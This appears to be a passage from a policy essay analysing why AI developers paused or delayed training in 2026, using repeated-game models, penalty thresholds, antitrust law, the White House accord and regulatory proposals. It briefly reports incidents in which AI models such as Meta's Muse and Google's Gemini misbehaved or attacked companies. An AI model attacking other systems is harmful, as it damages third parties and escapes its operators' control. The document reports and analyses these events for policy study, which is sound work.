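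OpenAI's August pause, Anthropic's summer pause and OpenAI's September pause each followed misbehaviour by the company's own models. A run of accidents across the industry therefore explains all three, so there is no need to invoke reciprocity.

Accidents do not fully explain developers' restraint, though. KTVU's list includes an attack by Meta's Muse, disclosed on 5 August, and attacks by Google's Gemini on three companies in May. Google disclosed the Gemini attacks on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Meta delayed Muse, but Google released its Gemini 4 models. Google may have considered its incidents less serious or slowed down in ways that outsiders cannot see.

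Anthropic's pretraining delay is the strongest candidate for reciprocity. By Amodei's account, no incident prompted it, and a month after OpenAI's September pause became public, Anthropic described its decision as recent. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, wrote that OpenAI had lost about the same amount of time that autumn because of its safety problems. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without falling behind its closest rival. In the stage game, it would get R, the payoff for holding back when a rival does too, rather than S, the payoff for holding back when the rival does not.

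But Amodei did not give this as a reason or make the delay conditional on anything OpenAI did. In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if its rivals verifiably did the same. As Tech Trenches points out, the November delay has no such condition, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends. A company playing tit for tat would also have had reason to hurry after Google's four releases, but Amodei said that Anthropic might wait longer.

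The accidents may also have contributed to this delay, although Amodei denied that any particular incident caused it. He had urged every company to treat the attack on Hugging Face as if it were its own incident. A company that did so would raise its standards without having had a new accident, and would appear to outsiders to be responding to a rival.

### Investors, publicity and chips

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised about $81 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei published his essay and the shares rose 15.9% in a day. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused.

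Critics had suspected a connection with Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) since June. The Executive Brief quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus calling Anthropic's talk of a pause "perfectly timed for the IPO". But if Anthropic had delayed training to attract investors, it should have advertised the delay before selling them shares. Instead, it mentioned the delay only as a risk. The listing could still explain why Anthropic waited until the end of November to publicise a decision it had made by late October.

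Anthropic also wanted to influence lawmakers. Amodei devoted much of the essay to proposed legislation, and Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. A company asking Congress to slow the industry is more persuasive if it has just slowed down itself. This would explain the publicity and perhaps part of the delay. It would also make the delay less informative to rivals, because a company that cared only about shaping the law might delay too.

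A desire for good publicity explains statements better than it explains moving 150 engineers away from products. It could explain a mostly fake pause, but one commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought an employee would expose the pretence. Another expected Amodei to fake a pause only in the last months before superintelligence, because doing so earlier would lose trust for very little gain. Similarly, players in a repeated game with a known end have less reason to protect their reputations as the end approaches. This reasoning supports confidence in this delay, but not in one announced just before superintelligence.

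A shortage of computing power is harder to rule out. A third commenter suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved its chips to their later training, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic may also not have had enough secure hardware in isolated clusters ready to start in November, once it had decided to protect its weights better. That would still be a delay for the sake of security, but stronger protection against theft also helps Anthropic keep its lead, so even a selfish company might have accepted the delay. An outsider would need to see the original schedule and a record of what the chips did in November and December to know how much Anthropic gave up.

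### What rivals have matched

The table lists the five cases in 2026 in which one company's move most resembles an answer to another's.

| First move | Possible answer | Time between them | What the second company matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a training pause, 18 August | Anthropic discloses its own | 13 days | Speed, but Anthropic had its own incidents and may have paused first |
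| Amodei calls for slower progress, 12 September | Altman agrees | Hours | Words |
| Anthropic commits itself to embedded evaluators, 12 September | OpenAI promises the same, then starts its programme on 16 November | Hours for the promise, nine weeks for the programme | Transparency, in part |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, by 25 September | Anthropic tells investors that it has delayed pretraining | One month | Speed, with no evidence that one caused the other |
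| Anthropic publicises its delay, 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits and promises data | Hours | Words and some transparency |

The commitments on evaluators are the clearest example of one company following another, because Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's. But OpenAI may have had another motive, because the White House accord it signed in late September recommended similar steps.

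Developers matched a rival's statements within hours, but took weeks to match its transparency and did so only partly. Nobody has shown that any developer slowed down because a rival had. It may have happened without being disclosed, since a company might not want to admit that its pace depends on a competitor's, especially while the legality of coordination is in doubt. But a developer deciding whether to hold back has only the public record to go on, and that gives it little reason to expect rivals to reciprocate.

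Better evidence would come from a slowdown that could not be accidental. For example, OpenAI could postpone a comparable training run because Anthropic had done so, and let evaluators confirm the original date. If OpenAI then resumed when Anthropic did, outsiders could see that each company's pace depended on the other's.

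## Whether restraint can last without enforcement

A penalty for racing might slow AI developers down where reciprocity has not. Either the developers or the state could impose one, so there are three possible arrangements:

- Self-sustaining restraint: nobody signs anything, and each developer holds back because it expects its rivals to race if it does not.
- A pledge with agreed penalties: developers promise one another to hold back, and any that breaks its promise pays a price they set beforehand.
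- A legal duty: the state requires restraint from every developer it governs, and fines or blocks those that race, whether or not they ever promised anything.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), a grim trigger sustains restraint when δ is at least 0.5. Suppose that a developer which breaks the truce also pays a penalty F, once. Its payoff in the year it cheats falls from T to T − F, and the condition becomes

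δ ≥ (T − F − R) / (T − F − P) = (2 − F) / (4 − F).

| Penalty F | Threshold for δ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 |

When F equals 2 (T − R), a developer whose rival holds back gets the same payoff from racing as from holding back. With a larger penalty, it does better by holding back, even in a single period. If its rival races, the developer still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, provided the pledge penalises only the one who broke the truce. Such a pledge with a penalty above 2 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which both developers may still race because neither trusts the other.

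A law would usually fine everyone who races. If the fine is above 2, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so trust no longer matters. But a fine between 1 and 2 could undermine a truce by removing the threat of retaliation. A developer whose rival has cheated would get less than 0 by racing in return, so it prefers to put up with the cheating, while the cheater still gets more than 3. The developers would then need a different threat, such as making the offender hold back while the victim races.

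These figures assume that every cheater pays the fine. If the chance of proving a breach is only 25%, F has to be 8 instead of 2. A prize for winning raises the required fine further. In the earlier example, if cheating raises the chance of winning a prize of 43 by 10 percentage points, the gain from cheating grows by 4.3. F then has to be 6.3, or about 25 if the chance of proof is 25%. It may also be impossible to collect a fine from a developer that has already won a race to superintelligence.

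### Punishing careless rivals and rewarding careful ones

In Han and colleagues' race model, conditional safety made no difference when the finish was near. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore gave safe developers a way to change their rivals' speed. A punisher always works safely and slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. In practice, it might report misconduct to the authorities or refuse to collaborate. A rewarder instead speeds up safe rivals, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Punishing or rewarding a rival also slows down the developer that does it.

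The table gives the disaster risk above which imitation favours punishers over unsafe developers. It applies the paper's formulas to a race of 100 steps in which a safe developer moves at speed 1, an unsafe one moves at speed 1.5, and punishment slows the punisher and its target equally.

| Cut in each side's speed | Risk above which punishers spread |
|---|---|
| none | 78% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 60% |
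| 1.5 or more | 33% |

With a cut of 1, the punisher stops altogether and the unsafe developer still wins, but it takes 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth much less per round. With a cut of 1.5, nobody ever finishes. Developers would all be better off being safe at any risk above 33%, so a punisher willing to keep both projects from finishing removes the dilemma completely. It is hard to imagine a company doing this to itself, but the virtual developers punish automatically, whether or not a real developer would choose to.

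Punishment suppresses useful work when unsafe work carries little risk and punishing slows the punisher a little but the offender a lot. Suppose it lowers the punisher's speed by 0.3, to 0.7, and the offender's by 1, to 0.5. The punisher then wins. Leaving aside the small income from the market, it earns about 70 a round against an unsafe rival and 50 against another punisher. Punishers therefore spread even if unsafe work carries no risk, although two unsafe developers would then earn 75 a round each. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

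Rewards do not have this drawback, because a safe developer that accepts rewards but gives none always does better than one that gives them. Rewarders stay rare, but they can help safe work spread. If a rewarder gives up 1.5 of its own speed to add 3 to another's, imitation favours rewarders over unsafe developers at any risk above 44%. Punishment usually works at least as well as rewards when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards while the risk is unknown, and sanctions once it is clearly high. However, rewards in this model make safe developers faster, so they don't help anyone who wants the frontier itself to advance more slowly.

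### Pledges that developers can refuse

A regulator who does not know the risk cannot tell whether punishment will help. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, address this problem by letting developers choose whether to expose themselves to sanctions. In their model, two developers can promise each other before a race to work safely, and the promise counts only if both make it. If one signs and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution such as the European Union can slow it down. A developer that declines to sign can work unsafely without penalty, but signers then work unsafely against it too.

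The last rule has the most effect on whether developers sign. Two signers earn 50 each per round. Any pair that includes a refuser works unsafely, and each earns 75 × (1 − d), where d is the disaster risk. If signing is free, developers earn more by signing when 50 is more than 75 × (1 − d), which happens when d is above 33%. Safety is better for all developers above the same threshold. Below it, they refuse to sign and nobody punishes them.

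The penalty is needed for developers that sign and then cheat. If punishing barely slows the punisher, the cheater loses the race. If it slows both sides by 1, the earlier risk threshold of 60% applies, and below it cheaters can spread and replace honest signers. Han and colleagues found some cheaters surviving in this case. They also included developers that sign and behave well but leave the punishing to others. Having an institution do the punishing avoids that problem, and it gave similar results.

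These results depend on the assumption that each pair of developers races separately, so a signer can be safe with one rival and unsafe with another. This fits frontier AI badly because a real company has one training schedule. If four companies sign and a fifth refuses, the four cannot race against the fifth while holding back among themselves.

The model also counts only the developers' own earnings, and a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If either developer's disaster ruined both, two unsafe developers would each earn 75 × (1 − d)², and safety would be better for them at any risk above 18%. Counting harm to the public would lower that threshold further. Over-regulation is less of a worry for a technology that might harm everyone than for an ordinary product.

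### The antitrust problem

American law may forbid such a pledge. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output. Felstead, writing on the legal site Lawfare in June 2026, points out that a coordinated pause would look like an agreement to limit output, since rival companies would be promising each other not to build or launch new models.

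Even a court that weighed the benefits might not count safety as one of them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on the question.

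The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the companies have a better defence than if they had agreed directly. One company's failed test would still restrict another's output.
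- If they promise one another to pause, a court may condemn the agreement automatically.

A plaintiff would use the same commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause last to prove an unlawful agreement. The law is therefore most lenient towards self-sustaining restraint, which has the fewest of these supports.

Companies can be sued over restraint even without a signed agreement. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei called for slower progress, a plaintiff had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to ABC15 Arizona's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused. In the stage game, such costs lower R, the payoff from mutual restraint. If they average 1 a year, the minimum δ needed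 to sustain restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If they average 2, mutual restraint is worth no more than a mutual race.

Lawyers have suggested several ways round the problem:

- Guidance: the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants it to say when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause.
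- Advance review: a company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends this for narrowly defined projects. It also points to a 2014 statement that lets companies share information about cyber threats, but that statement does not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.
- An existing safe harbour: the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.
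- A statute: if Congress required developers to stop at certain levels of capability, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term.

Several present and former officials deny that an exemption is needed. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. This should reassure companies that want to share test methods more than those that want to agree on how fast to develop AI. David Lawrence, the division's former policy director, goes further and argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law already protects agreements with that purpose, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA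 veulent ralentir*. No court has yet tested this argument in a case about AI.

### Who pays for the restraint

Antitrust lawyers have good reason to be suspicious of a truce between developers, because the theory that explains how they could keep it also explains how cartels work. Green and Porter's model of price wars, for example, is about firms that agree to produce less. If "race" in the prisoner's dilemma meant "cut prices", every threshold for δ would stay the same. R, the two companies' payoff from holding back, does not include customers' losses.

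In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a safety agreement can be hard to tell from a cartel. Fiercer competition lowers the level of hazard needed for two firms to sustain joint pacing, and that level approaches zero when each firm's progress hurts its rival almost as much as it benefits the firm itself. Such firms would gain from slowing down together even if there were almost no danger to avoid. Their customers would wait longer for better models and get hardly any extra safety.

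Rivals can also collude to be less careful. According to Clubic, a group of carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to cut emissions further than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. A shared safety standard for AI could likewise discourage companies from exceeding it.

An agreement's terms are better evidence of its purpose than its effect on the speed of development. A safety agreement does not need to cover prices or the sale of existing models. It can also specify in advance the test for resuming work, and let new companies join on the same terms. Customers would still lose something from a delay, but they would know the reason for it.

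### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company undertakes to do four things:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems;
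- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole process.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* objects that the accord's 308 words contain no deadlines and no consequences for a company that ignores it, and that every signatory already had the kind of controls it calls for. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have also not agreed on a common auditor or a single testing method.

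The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. There is still no penalty for missing a date.

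Nothing in the accord limits how fast anyone develops AI, so a company could meet every deadline while racing. The accord hardly changes the payoffs. It might help companies observe each other a little better, but the auditors report to each company's own board, and rivals may learn nothing from them. It mainly affects expectations. All six companies now have the same dates to meet, and the accord says its steps may later become law, which gives them a reason to prepare.

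### Proposals with more force

Amodei's essay of 30 November sets out five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

1. Companies must assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
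2. The government, or auditors it approves, must test the models and audit the companies. The authorities could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
3. Companies must admit independent evaluators with employee-like access.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company must wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
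5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could block their training or deployment.

The shared standards that Altman and Brockman called for on the same day are less specific. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, the three companies were already discussing an industry standards body in September, and Altman told employees that the body should not depend on US government leadership.

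| Proposal | Payoffs | What rivals can observe | Expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Little change | More, if the reports are public | Some change |
| Tests and audits | A blocked model earns nothing | More | Each company expects the others to face the same tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Little change | More, and sooner | Promises become easier to believe |
| Waiting period | Racing ahead earns less | No change without inspection | Each expects the others to wait |
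| Standards for each level of capability | A blocked model earns nothing | More, through the tests | Companies know beforehand when they must stop |
| OpenAI's shared standards | No change unless customers, courts or regulators use them | Breaches become easier to recognise | The largest effect, because companies agree on what restraint means |

Only the proposals that let an authority block a model, or make a company wait, work like the penalty F. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that the others would have much force. He argues that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little, and adds that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for a Californian law and another that it actually follows.

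The waiting period also needs a clearer definition. If it applied only to a model that advances the frontier, a follower that merely caught up would not have to wait. A leader three months ahead could lose much of its lead every time it improved its model. That would weaken its reason to push ahead but also make the contest closer.

Some lawmakers want a much stronger law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. A ban would not depend on companies agreeing on how fast to develop AI, but someone would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it.

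### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly. According to Clubic, he regards their request for an antitrust exemption as election propaganda and a pretext for a cartel. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made a similar remark, quoted by Mondaq: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". AI Central applies the charge to the accord as well, arguing that if its four steps became law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller companies and developers of open models would have to pay for new teams and auditors.

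Lawrence's argument rebuts part of the charge, since an agreement that prevents a catastrophe is not an ordinary cartel. The details of Amodei's proposal weaken the charge further. Small companies would be exempt, states could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed the rules could still be liable for harm it carelessly caused. A company looking for protection would normally ask for a ban on stricter state laws and for immunity if it followed the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about whether a waiver is needed. Business Today reports that Anthropic proposed a limited one and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane called it unnecessary.

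But the exemption for small companies ends when one of them catches up and becomes a serious rival. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam objects that only the incumbents can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would end up writing the rules. Such barriers could also make restraint easier. In Han and colleagues' model, safety spreads at risks above 78% with two developers, but only above 94% with five. A rule that kept newcomers out could therefore both raise the incumbents' profits and reduce the danger, so nobody could infer the companies' motives from its effects.

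Sacks's charge is most convincing against an exemption without new duties, which would let the largest companies coordinate without requiring anything from them in return. The waiting period burdens the leading companies most, so the charge is least convincing there.

### Developers in China

An American law would not bind developers in China. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed the American frontier by the full 90 days and Chinese developers carried on as before, a six-month lead would last for two generations of models. With 60-day waits, a 12-month lead would last for six generations. The real delay would be shorter, since other research could continue during the wait.

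Amodei's answer is to slow Chinese developers down as well. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on advanced chips. Export controls can protect the American lead, which gives American companies more time to be careful. But they don't give China a reason to hold back, because they apply whether it races or not. Threatening to tighten them if China sped up, or offering to relax them if it slowed down, would be closer to the trigger strategies in the repeated game. However, relaxing them would give up some of the lead they are meant to protect.

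A domestic law could still make an international agreement easier to reach. Without one, an American president who promised China a slowdown would depend on several companies to keep the promise. A law would let the government bind all of them at once, making the negotiation closer to a game between two players. China would have to be able to bind its own developers too, and each government would need some way to check what the other's companies were training.
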